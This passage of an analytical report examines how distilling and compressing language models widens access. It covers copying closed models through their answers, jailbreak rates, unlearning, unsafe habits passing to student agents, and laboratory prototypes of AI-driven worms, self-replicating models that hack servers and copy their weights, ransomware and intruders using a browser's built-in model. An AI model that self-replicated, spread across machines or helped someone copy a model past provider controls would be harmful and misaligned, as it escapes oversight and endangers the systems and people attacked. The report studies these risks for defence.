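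Distillation therefore seems to do two things, and how much it does of each depends on the student. It can bring out latent abilities with few examples when the student is large and already knows the subject. It can also teach a student to do things it could not do before, though this takes much more training data. Those abilities are new, because the same model before distillation fails even with hundreds of attempts. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, and almost all the comparisons with hundreds of attempts used models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights.

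### Whether the teacher is a ceiling

The abilities R1's students gained already existed in R1, which outscored all six students on all four tests in the earlier table. A student that only imitates its teacher's text has no obvious way to surpass the teacher, but developers can do more than train it to imitate one teacher.

A student that learns from several teachers can outperform a typical individual teacher. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks of the same size and averaged their predictions. The average classified 61.1% of short sound segments correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network. A student no larger than any one of the ten reached 60.8% by learning from the average. Distilling from several language models with different strengths might similarly produce a student that is better overall than any of them, though not necessarily better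 than the best teacher in each subject.

Developers can also train the student on only the teacher's correct answers. If the teacher answers a question correctly one time in eight, the student may then become more reliable than the teacher on that question. This happened when Kim and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers, so the teacher was an earlier version of the student. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training questions, but by only 0.8 points, or four problems in 500, on new ones. That gain is too small to count as an improvement, since another of their measurements put the original model's score on the same test 2 points lower.

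Further training after distillation is probably the most promising of these routes. In Xu and colleagues' recipe, the last two stages added 14 points on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not R1 would have given them, so the method does not limit the student to R1's level. The small model still scored 22 points below the 79.8% that DeepSeek reports for R1, and its small size may be the reason.

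A student might also combine its teacher's way of reasoning with knowledge from its parent that the teacher lacks. For example, a model trained on specialist chemistry could learn from R1 how to work through a long problem, and then solve problems that neither it nor R1 could solve before. Distillation would then have helped create an ability that no model had before. The mathematics experiments do not test this, because the teacher was stronger than the student at mathematics.

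Testing the parent is clearly not enough to set an upper limit on what a student can do. Tests of the teacher are a better guide when a small student imitates a much stronger model, but they become less reliable when the student has several teachers, specialist knowledge of its own or a lot of training after distillation.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

Distillation can work from text alone, so a person can copy some of a model's ability without having its weights. Anyone who can ask a closed model questions can save the answers and train another model on them. The provider's controls apply while the person is collecting the answers, but not to the model trained on them.

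In DeepSeek's safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. With DeepSeek's separate risk-control system on, the rate was 4.3%. Training a student model on R1's answers doesn't reproduce this system, and DeepSeek advises developers who use open models to add comparable controls.

The controls still limit what someone can copy, because distilling dangerous instructions directly requires getting the teacher to write them, and a good filter makes that difficult. But filters against dangerous content aren't meant to block mathematics or ordinary programming. A copier can collect thousands of harmless solutions, use them to transfer some of the teacher's general reasoning to a student, and then use other material to train the student on a dangerous subject. Whether this works depends on how well reasoning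 learned in one subject carries over to another, and on how much the student knows about the second.

Copying a model is easier for its provider to notice when it takes more questions. Requests for Hu and colleagues' 920 answers could pass for those of a keen mathematics student. The answers would total about 8 million tokens if each used 8,793 tokens of reasoning, R1's average for competition problems. The 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's student models would be much harder to collect unnoticed from a single account, although a copier could spread the questions over many accounts. A provider can also show only the model's final answers and hide its reasoning, which probably makes a copy considerably worse because the student models described above learned from the worked steps.

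It may be hard to prove that someone copied a model. Similar style is one clue, since the student that Hu and colleagues trained used characteristic words about as often as R1 did. But a developer can reproduce that style without contacting the provider, by training on answers from the model that someone else has published. Xu and colleagues, for example, took part of their training data from three public collections containing about 350,000 worked solutions.

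R1's students mainly reduced the hardware needed. At 4 bits per weight, R1 would take about 336 GB, while the 32-billion-weight student takes 16 GB. The students did not get around a provider's restrictions, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and released the students itself. A student copied from a closed model can make a larger difference to its users. If no open-weight model has a particular ability, the student may give it to people whom the provider had refused to serve. The ability would be new to them, though the closed model already had it.

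### Abilities the student does not inherit

Distillation can also fail to pass on abilities that are latent in the teacher. An unlearned ability is usually still latent, and a little extra training can restore it. A student learns from what its teacher does, so it learns little about an ability the teacher no longer displays. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to make unlearning last.

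Researchers trained models with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, then used three standard unlearning methods to suppress the Korean. They distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size. They then tried to restore the Korean by training each model on Korean text for 500 steps at several learning rates, and used each model's fastest recovery for the comparison. The unlearned models recovered quickly. The students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar when the researchers tried to suppress multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

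One of their comparisons also shows that a model can have latent abilities that don't appear in its behavior. They trained a model that knew Korean to imitate one that had never seen any, until their outputs were almost identical. They then trained a model with random weights to do the same. Both behaved as if they had never learned Korean, so a tester could not have told them apart by asking questions, but the one that had known Korean relearned it much faster.

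Starting from random weights is expensive, because the student has to relearn everything else as well. Lee and colleagues therefore propose damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

At α = 0, the weights don't change. As α rises, the old weights contribute less, relearning takes longer and the repair takes more computation. β sets the strength of the noise and matters less. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data. The method used 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

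The results were weaker for weapons-related knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested a 2-billion-weight Gemma model on multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Their method slowed relearning in every configuration they tried, but scores on a general exam were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used to train it originally.

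Most distillation for local use would not bring this benefit, because the student usually starts from an existing model. DeepSeek's students began as Qwen and Llama models and may have kept whatever dangerous knowledge those models had. Distilling from a carefully cleaned teacher can't remove that knowledge, as the Korean experiment showed. Even a student that starts from random weights can learn the missing subject later if someone has suitable training material, though it would need more training than a model in which the ability was only suppressed.

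A teacher's habits can be harder to keep out of a student than its hidden abilities. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that, among models that act by calling other software, students of an unsafe teacher became less safe even though the researchers had filtered the training data. Unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting, and in another it was 20.0 points higher than in a comparable control, with large differences between training runs. Neither a keyword filter nor a separate auditor prevented this. The students were no less capable, so the change was in their propensity to behave unsafely.

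The contrast with unlearning makes sense if students pick up whatever influences their teacher's output. An ability the teacher never uses may barely affect its answers, while a habit can affect many of them in ways that a filter misses. So a developer who has removed every dangerous example from the training data still can't be sure how the student will behave. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* recommends testing the teacher and the student directly, in situations where the safe action is not obvious.

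## How much does compression widen access, and can cheap attempts make up for lost accuracy?

Compression lets more people run a model and lets each of them run it more often. Those extra runs could make up for some of the accuracy lost to compression if several cheap attempts can replace one good one.

### Cheaper training and cheaper use

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer's money buys computation, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and the computation buys performance, at a rate that depends on the training methods. If a developer spends i on training, the performance is

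p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the methods. Both improve over time, with two results. Reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance than before (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student could then afford the old performance, while a company that still had $1,000 to spend could aim higher.

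In Pilz and colleagues' model of how AI abilities spread, the biggest spenders reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else follows as costs fall. The leaders stay ahead unless performance reaches a point where further improvement is of little use. Pilz and colleagues want governments and developers to prepare defenses before dangerous abilities spread, though they doubt that better models will always help defenders more than attackers, especially in biotechnology.

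The basic model assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights lets others skip the cost of training. Someone who downloads a model pays only to run it, so the main limits are memory and the price of each answer. Here the access effect adds users instead of developers, and it adds them in jumps. A developer with half the budget can still train a somewhat worse model, but a model that needs 64 GB of memory won't fit on a 32 GB card. The card's owner usually has to wait until someone publishes a smaller version.

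A user with a fixed amount of memory can run a larger model by storing its weights in fewer bits, and this usually gives better performance than a smaller model at higher precision. *The case for 4-bit precision* (2022) compared models with 19 million to 176 billion weights and found that 4 bits per weight gave the best performance for a given total number of bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compared three models that each need about 7.8 GB: one with 4 billion weights at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. Both low-precision models beat the 16-bit model on every test. The researchers trained them with rounding from the start, so the result doesn't show that a finished model would still perform well if rounded to 1 bit.

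A company with a data center gains no performance by compressing its best model, because it could already run the original. Compression does let it serve more customers with the same machines or put the savings toward a larger model. In the short run, though, compression helps hobbyists more than the company and narrows the gap between what each can run.

### How far a gaming card lags behind

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, tried to measure how far local models lag behind the best ones in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). It found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

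Epoch first calculated the largest model that would fit on each card. It assumed 4-bit weights taking 0.54 bytes each, 6.6 GiB (a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte) for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. This gave a limit of about 40 billion weights for a 32 GB card and 28 billion for the previous generation's 24 GB card. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models under the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

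The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 7.3 months on a broad exam and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, it was 12.4 months. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the average. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, although users' votes are also an imperfect measure.

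Epoch assumed 4-bit quantization when deciding which models to count, but many of the scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision copies on servers, according to an article by a member of the Hugging Face community. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that 4-bit quantization usually lowers a model's score on the index by 1 to 3 points. The best score available on a laptop rose by about 1.5 points a month over the period the article covers, so correcting for quantization might add up to two months to the lag.

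Long answers would need more working memory. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the working memory to 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the 32 GB card would have room for only about 25 billion weights. But a user willing to wait for slower answers could run a larger model by keeping part of it in slower memory, which Epoch expects would shrink the gap modestly.

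Newer evidence about home computers is more limited. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best open model it could run scored 10 on the index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as intelligent. The rise also doesn't show how far the laptop lagged behind the best closed models, which were improving too.

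Epoch's more recent scores allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, few enough to fit on the gaming card at 4 bits. When it came out in February 2026, it scored 144.9 on Epoch's general capability index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, released in April 2025). This suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, at the long end of the range for 2025. This is only one model, its score could plausibly be from 141 to 151, and the hosted version may differ from the one people can download. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the lag between home computers and the frontier is shrinking.

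People with more hardware wait less for open models to catch up with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared open-weight models of any size with the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

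Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that poor service from the companies hosting open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber ability.

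These lags measure what people could run, but it is much harder to find out who actually runs models at home. Hosting sites count downloads, but one company may download the same file thousands of times, and many people who download a model never use it. A scan of the internet can find only machines left open to outside connections, and a careful attacker would probably not leave one open.

### How much of the catch-up comes from compression

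Home users get better models because they can compress a given model, because developers train small models better or distill larger ones into them, and because hardware improves. Epoch names distillation, better graphics cards and the fast growth of open models as causes of the short lag, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Its data do allow a rough estimate for 4-bit quantization. With the same allowance for working memory, a 32 GB card can hold about 11 billion weights at 16 bits. The table compares the best model in Epoch's list below that size with the best one that fits at 4 bits. For each, it also lists the closed model that performed about as well.

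| Test | Best that fits at 16 bits | Level with | Best that fits at 4 bits | Level with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 62.6 | o1-mini, September 2024 (62) | 74.0 | o1, December 2024 (75) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 42 | o1-mini, September 2024 (43) | 53 | o1, December 2024 (52) |
| MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) | 74 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (74) | 82 | o1, December 2024 (84) |

In August 2025, quantization gave the owner of a gaming card access to models about three months more advanced on two tests and up to seven months on the third. These figures are very rough, because o1 was a large jump over earlier models and the scores don't include the losses from quantization. But they suggest that without quantization, the models that fit on the card would have lagged by about a year rather than several.

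Training seems to have mattered more than quantization. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model scored 18% on GPQA Diamond in October 2023, which is worse than guessing. By March 2025, an LG model of nearly the same size scored 62.6%. Quantization did not contribute to either score. Distillation accounts for some of the improvement in small models. Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 47%, and the same-sized version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62%.

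The laptop results support the same conclusion. In 2024, the laptop's best model was a 70-billion-weight Llama, which fitted only after quantization. Two years later, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights scored 46. It would take 54 GB at 16 bits, so it could fit on the laptop uncompressed. The top score of 47 came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights and fitted only with most of them reduced to about 2 bits. Heavy compression therefore gained one point over the much smaller Qwen model, and the compressed copy may have lost that point, since 47 is the full-precision version's score.

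Some newer models are also designed to use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This makes them much faster on a home computer, though all the weights still have to fit in memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights per token, raised the laptop's best score from 14 to 33. Its published weights are mostly 4-bit, so design, training and low precision all contributed to the increase.

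*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the causes of improvement in local models. Models that use at most 20 billion weights at a time answered 23.2% of real questions correctly, or at least as well as a much larger model, in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3, which the paper splits into a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better hardware. It does not estimate the effect of compression separately.

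The split between models and hardware also depends on the measure. Per unit of energy, the gain was 18 times, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. The hardware factor is larger on this measure because newer processors also finish sooner. Models therefore account for about two-fifths of the improvement per unit of energy, compared with about two-thirds on the other measure (comparing logarithms, since the factors multiply).

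It is also hard to tell how much compression has lowered prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, but attributes much of this to cheaper hardware, pricing decisions, distillation and training small models for unusually long so that they cost less to run. For open models on GPQA Diamond, better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a wide range of 1.5 to 6.8. That figure would include the effect of quantization, but nobody seems to have measured it separately.

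### When cheap attempts add up

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time and each attempt costs $1. With $20, a user gets 20 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

Now suppose a compressed copy succeeds only 0.8% of the time, but an attempt costs $0.25. The same $20 buys 80 attempts, and the chance is

1 − 0.992^80 = 47%

The copy is less likely to succeed on each attempt, but the user is more than twice as likely to succeed with it because the same budget buys more attempts. When success is rare, the user's chance of succeeding on a given budget is roughly proportional to the success rate per attempt divided by the price per attempt. In this example, the parent would be the better buy only if the copy's success rate fell below about 0.25%.

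4-bit quantization alone can give at most about a fourfold saving, because the computer reads a quarter as many bytes for each token. Running a model at home also isn't always the cheapest option. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-center processors delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local ones running the same models, so a rented parent may cost less per attempt than the example assumes.

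The calculation also requires attempts to be independent. If the model always fails for the same reason, such as a fact it has wrong, the eightieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Suppose compression reduces the success rate to zero on a fifth of tasks and leaves it at 1% on the rest. The average success rate is still 0.8%, and 80 attempts still succeed on 44% of tasks. But no number of attempts can raise that share above 80%, whereas the parent model could eventually solve every task.

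Someone also has to check whether each attempt succeeded, which takes money or time. If each check costs $4, an attempt costs $5 with the parent and $4.25 with the copy. The $20 now buys four attempts with either, giving the parent a 3.9% chance of success and the copy 3.2%. In this example, the copy's advantage disappears once a check costs more than $2.75. Cheap attempts therefore help most where a program can do the checking. They help less when a failure has consequences, such as alerting the target of an attack.

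Checking partway through a task makes an even larger difference. In the earlier example of a 50-step project, a model that got each step right 98% of the time finished 36% of its runs, while one that was right 99% of the time finished 61%. If the user can only check the final result, the weaker model needs two full runs to have about the same chance of success as the stronger model has in one. If the user can check every step and retry a failed step once, the weaker model finishes about 98% of the time.

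### Experiments with repeated attempts

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested this on programming problems. Each model wrote several programs per problem, and the researchers ran them on visible tests. They picked a program that passed, or the one the model assigned the highest probability if none did, and checked it for correctness with separate hidden tests. The table shows Qwen programming models, with eight attempts for the smaller ones and one for the largest.

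| Test | 3 billion, eight attempts | 7 billion, eight attempts | 14 billion, eight attempts | 32 billion, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 56.6% |

The 7-billion-weight model used less than a quarter of the largest model's memory, yet it roughly matched that model on two tests (its lead on LiveCodeBench was less than one problem out of 175) and beat it on the other two. The smallest model still fell short on two tests, so eight attempts did not make up for every difference in size.

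These are separate models of different sizes, not compressed copies of the largest. For a cleaner comparison, Galanti and colleagues tested a version of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model compressed to 1 bit per weight. On all four benchmarks, it needed two to four attempts to match the accuracy the 16-bit original reached in one, and it used less than a tenth of the memory. The 1-bit version could therefore still produce many of the answers it seemed to have lost, at least for programming problems with tests to check them.

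Extra attempts can cost surprisingly little time. To produce a token, the computer reads all the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Once it has read a weight, it can use it for several answers in parallel. The number of parallel answers at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck is about

b × F / (2 × M)

where b is the number of bytes per weight, F is the number of calculations the processor can do per second and M is the number of bytes it can read per second. (The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.) For 16-bit weights on an H100, a data-center processor, the result is 295. At 4 bits it would be about 74, because the reading finishes sooner.

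Real savings are smaller than this simple estimate suggests. On one of NVIDIA's data-center processors, the 7-billion-weight model finished its eight attempts 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast as the largest model finished one. On Apple computers, which have less spare arithmetic capacity, a smaller model could be faster and use less energy than a 14-billion-weight one when it needed only two to four attempts. A home user can therefore run some extra attempts with little added time or energy, but probably not dozens.

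Some failures remained however many programs the models wrote. On LiveCodeBench, the models never produced a correct program for some problems. On BigCodeBench, the main difficulty came when the models had to write their own tests, which often didn't separate correct programs from wrong ones. A user with a new task will often have to rely on such tests, since nobody has prepared any for it.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows that the value of repeated attempts depends heavily on how answers are checked. It measures causal reasoning before and after 4-bit quantization, using tasks where a program can verify the answers.

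| Model | First attempt correct | At least one correct answer | Correct answer chosen by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, full precision | 23.6% | 50.9% | 43.8% |
| 7 billion, 4 bits | 14.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| 32 billion, full precision | not given | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| 32 billion, 4 bits | not given | 68.0% | 61.9% |

The smaller model lost 41% of its score to quantization on the first attempt, but only 12% with several attempts and the checker. The larger model lost almost nothing. When a vote replaced the checker in choosing among the 4-bit model's answers, the score was only 17.7%, so most of the benefit of repeated attempts came from being able to recognize a good answer.

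With repeated attempts, the 4-bit model scored 38.4%, compared with 23.6% for a single attempt by its parent. But the parent scored 43.8% when it also had several attempts and the checker. Most of the comparisons by Galanti and colleagues also give the larger model only one attempt. Such comparisons are useful to someone who has to choose between one answer from the larger model and several from the smaller one, but they don't show that the compressed model can do something its parent can't.

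Memory can also limit how far extra computation helps. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) compares using memory for a larger reasoning model with using it for a longer chain of reasoning. Below roughly 4 GB of weights, a larger model was the better choice. For example, a 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits beat a 1.7-billion-weight model at 8 bits, even though the smaller model could write 18,000 tokens and the larger one only 10,000. Above that size, longer reasoning was the better choice. Extra reasoning is therefore least likely to make up for a lack of size in models that fit on a phone, but it can help a good deal in the larger models that fit on a gaming card.

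## Does a model small enough to run anywhere make new kinds of attack possible?

Easier access to a model usually lets more people do the same thing, or do it more often. Compression can also make new systems possible without giving the model new abilities, because some systems work only if the model fits on the machine at hand. Suppose someone wants a program that can make decisions inside a factory network with no internet connection. A compressed copy that fits on one of the factory's computers would make this possible, even if it made twice as many mistakes as a hosted model, because the program couldn't reach the hosted model at all.

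Attacks that use a local model are the best argument that access can itself amount to a new capability. The attacker doesn't need an account that a provider could close, and there is no traffic to a provider for defenders to block. Malicious software could also run the model on its victims' computers at their expense.

One can test the argument by taking an attack that uses a local model, imagining the model on a remote server instead, and seeing what the attacker loses. Researchers have built several prototypes that make this comparison possible, all in laboratories.

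### A worm that adapts to its targets

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a fixed method of attack, so the right security update stopped it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that instead uses a language model to study each machine, look for a weakness and devise an attack for it.

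The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built elaborate agent software around the model. It splits an attack into stages, shows the model only what it needs at each stage, records what has already failed, and supplies ready-made tools for steps the model tends to get wrong. Infected machines with a powerful enough graphics card are meant to run the model, and the other infected machines send their requests to them.

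The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 88% of the machines it controlled. (The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network. The paper gives 73.8%, which is their share of the 31.3 weaknesses.) The network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran security software, and each could reach all the others.

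A single attempt by the worm to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out. The worm could still spread despite these failures because its copies kept trying, and an attacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked. The agent software also made up for some gaps in the model's knowledge by giving it published descriptions of flaws that became public after its training ended. On three machines with such flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

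The main runs used a shared pool of 30 graphics cards, an average of two per run, in place of stolen computing power. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with graphics cards to see whether it could run the model there. It installed the model and started a copy of itself that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Starting an ordinary copy, which relies on a model elsewhere, worked in 30 of 32. Each part of a self-sustaining worm therefore worked, but the main runs did not test all the parts together.

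Guan and colleagues withhold the model's name to make misuse harder. They describe it as an open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on one data-center card with 80 GB of memory, but do not say how many bits it uses per weight. They say they did not alter the model, so they probably used a version that was already quantized. A card of that size can hold at most 40 billion weights at 16 bits or 160 billion at 4 bits, so quantization may have greatly widened their choice of models. But a model that needs an 80 GB card, though small by data-center standards, is far from able to run anywhere.

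### What the worm owes to a small model

Guan and colleagues call their result a qualitative shift in what malicious software can do because the worm adapts to each target, needs no commercial provider that could refuse to serve it, and runs on its victims' hardware, which reduces the attacker's cost per additional infection to zero.

Adapting an attack to its target doesn't require a small model. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models change the economics of crime because they can tailor an attack to each device, for example by picking out the messages most useful for blackmailing its owner. A hosted model could do this just as well. Guan and colleagues themselves cite an espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, its hosted model Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work.

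Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success to the agent software. They think earlier evaluations judged models of this size too weak for such attacks largely because those tests used simpler software. When their model had to install copies of the worm without special tools, it kept making errors in its commands. The 88% success rate came after they built tools for the job. This part of the shift therefore comes mostly from the software built around the model.

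Independence from providers comes from open weights, whatever the model's size. A smaller model only makes the attacker's server cheaper.

A model's size matters most when an attack runs on stolen hardware. The less memory the model needs, the more victims' machines can run it. A worm with copies of the model on several infected machines can lose any one of them and continue, while a worm that relies on the attacker's server stops adapting when someone shuts the server down or blocks the connection. But the worm needs only a few machines that can hold the model, so shrinking the model further would help it less than the factory example suggests. In the Toronto network, 28 of the 33 machines had no graphics card and were meant to use a model running elsewhere.

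### Models that copy their own weights

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the step that the main Toronto runs left out by asking models to break into a server with a graphics card and install a working language model there. Open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model's weights instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

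| Attacking model | Where it ran | Runs | Working copy installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Provider's servers | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Provider's servers | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | One 80 GB card | 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Two 80 GB cards | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | One 80 GB card | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | One 80 GB card | 25 | 0% |

The most successful attacker was a hosted model, so skill at breaking in doesn't depend on running locally. Unlike Claude, the Qwen models can take their weights with them, because Alibaba published those weights. The 27-billion-weight model beat the 122-billion one, but it belongs to a newer generation and used different agent software, so the result doesn't show that smaller models are better at this. The two 35-billion-weight models are a cleaner comparison, because they are the same size and ran on the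 same kind of card. The newer one succeeded and the older one never did, probably because the newer one was trained better.

Compression still reduced the hardware the attack required. The files of the 122-billion-parameter model took about 119 GB, which implies roughly 8 bits per weight. At 16 bits they would take 244 GB, and the model would need four data-center cards instead of two. Air and colleagues note that their smaller models are within the size limit Epoch AI calculated for a gaming card. But that limit assumes 4-bit weights, and they ran the models only on data-center cards, so it is not yet known whether a copy that fits on a gaming card can still carry out the attack.

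In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a machine in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next server, and the whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The targets were again easy, with one simple flaw each and no defenses, and the researchers told the model which server to attack.

The two studies make a fair case that such a system is new. Worms and AI agents that break into computers already existed, but neither team knew of an earlier system that combined the two and carried its own model. The models already had the abilities these systems use, since both teams used them as published. Most users cannot use the Toronto worm for now, because its developers have not released the agent software.

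### PromptLock and the remote alternative

In 2025 the security company ESET reported PromptLock, a piece of ransomware (software that locks or steals a victim's files and demands payment) that used a language model to write its attack code as it ran. It turned out to be an academic prototype, according to *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026). Raz, Udeshi and colleagues developed the design at New York University and describe it in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025).

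The program that reaches the victim's computer contains instructions in ordinary language instead of finished attack code. It sends these instructions to a model and runs the code that the model returns. The model can be on a commercial service or on a server that the attacker controls. Raz and colleagues used open-weight models for their experiments, partly because commercial providers block such requests and close accounts. The victim's computer needs an internet connection, but it doesn't need a graphics card or a copy of the model.

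PromptLock therefore has two of the three features that Guan and colleagues emphasize. It adapts to each victim, and it can work without a commercial provider. The code also differs each time, which makes it harder to detect for security software that looks for known malicious code. None of this requires a model that fits on the victim's machine.

An attacker who relies on a remote server can't work offline. A defender can stop the attack by blocking the connection, and the authorities can seize the server. The attacker also has to pay for the server or steal one. These drawbacks affect how long an attack lasts and what it costs more than what it can do while it is running. The exception is a network with no outside connection, where PromptLock could do nothing but an attack using a local model could still run.

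According to the researchers, ransomware directed by a language model from start to finish was new, although the models could already write short programs. The attack does not depend on compression, but compression could make the server cheaper and so might let more people carry it out.

### A model that is already there

Some computers now come with a language model that their owners may not know about. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a 2 to 4 GB model, for tasks such as summarizing web pages. Microsoft is adding similar models to Edge and Windows. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, November 2026) examines what an intruder could do with Gemini Nano after gaining access to someone's computer.

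Fleshman and Lucas built a simulated operation in which the model had to read a password from a photograph, open a locked archive, find the one file out of five that contained a secret key, and copy it to a folder. The model succeeded in 60% of trials when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a running checklist. Seven of the nine failures with the plan began with misreading the password, and in the other two the model copied the wrong file. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is an unreliable planner but reliable at following a plan. "Reliable" overstates an 82% success rate, and the plan also included the password's location, so the researchers supplied much of the judgment.

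The model did better at sorting files. It flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords or keys. Of the files it flagged, 90% actually contained them when the other files were ordinary program code, but only 65% did when the other files included realistic decoys. An intruder could find many of these files with an ordinary text search, and the study does not compare the model with that method.

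A remote model would probably give the intruder better results, but the victim's data or descriptions of it would have to leave the machine during the attack, and a defender might notice. The trials with the built-in model produced no network traffic. The built-in model therefore mainly helps an intruder avoid detection and work faster than they would by reading the files by hand.

This attack depends on the model being small, because Google can only ship one that ordinary computers can run. It doesn't require open weights, since the intruder never has to obtain the model separately. The browser study is therefore the clearest example of an attack that depends on compact models, though the attack is modest. Google provides the model for reading and summarizing, so the attack gives it no new abilities. Those abilities add little for an intruder who could bring a model along, and more for one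 who can't do so without being noticed. The idea isn't entirely new either, since Fleshman and Lucas cite earlier work in which an attacker used a model that the victim had installed, but more machines now have one.

### Models small enough to hide

In the most extreme case, a tiny model would run inside the malicious program itself. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion weights on two programming tasks that such software might need. The largest solved both almost every time within five attempts, but only when the researchers described the task as an algorithm and supplied examples. An attacker who can spell out the algorithm could probably write the program too. The model would still add variety by writing the code differently each time, but Hortea and colleagues consider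 these models too demanding for widespread use in today's malicious software.

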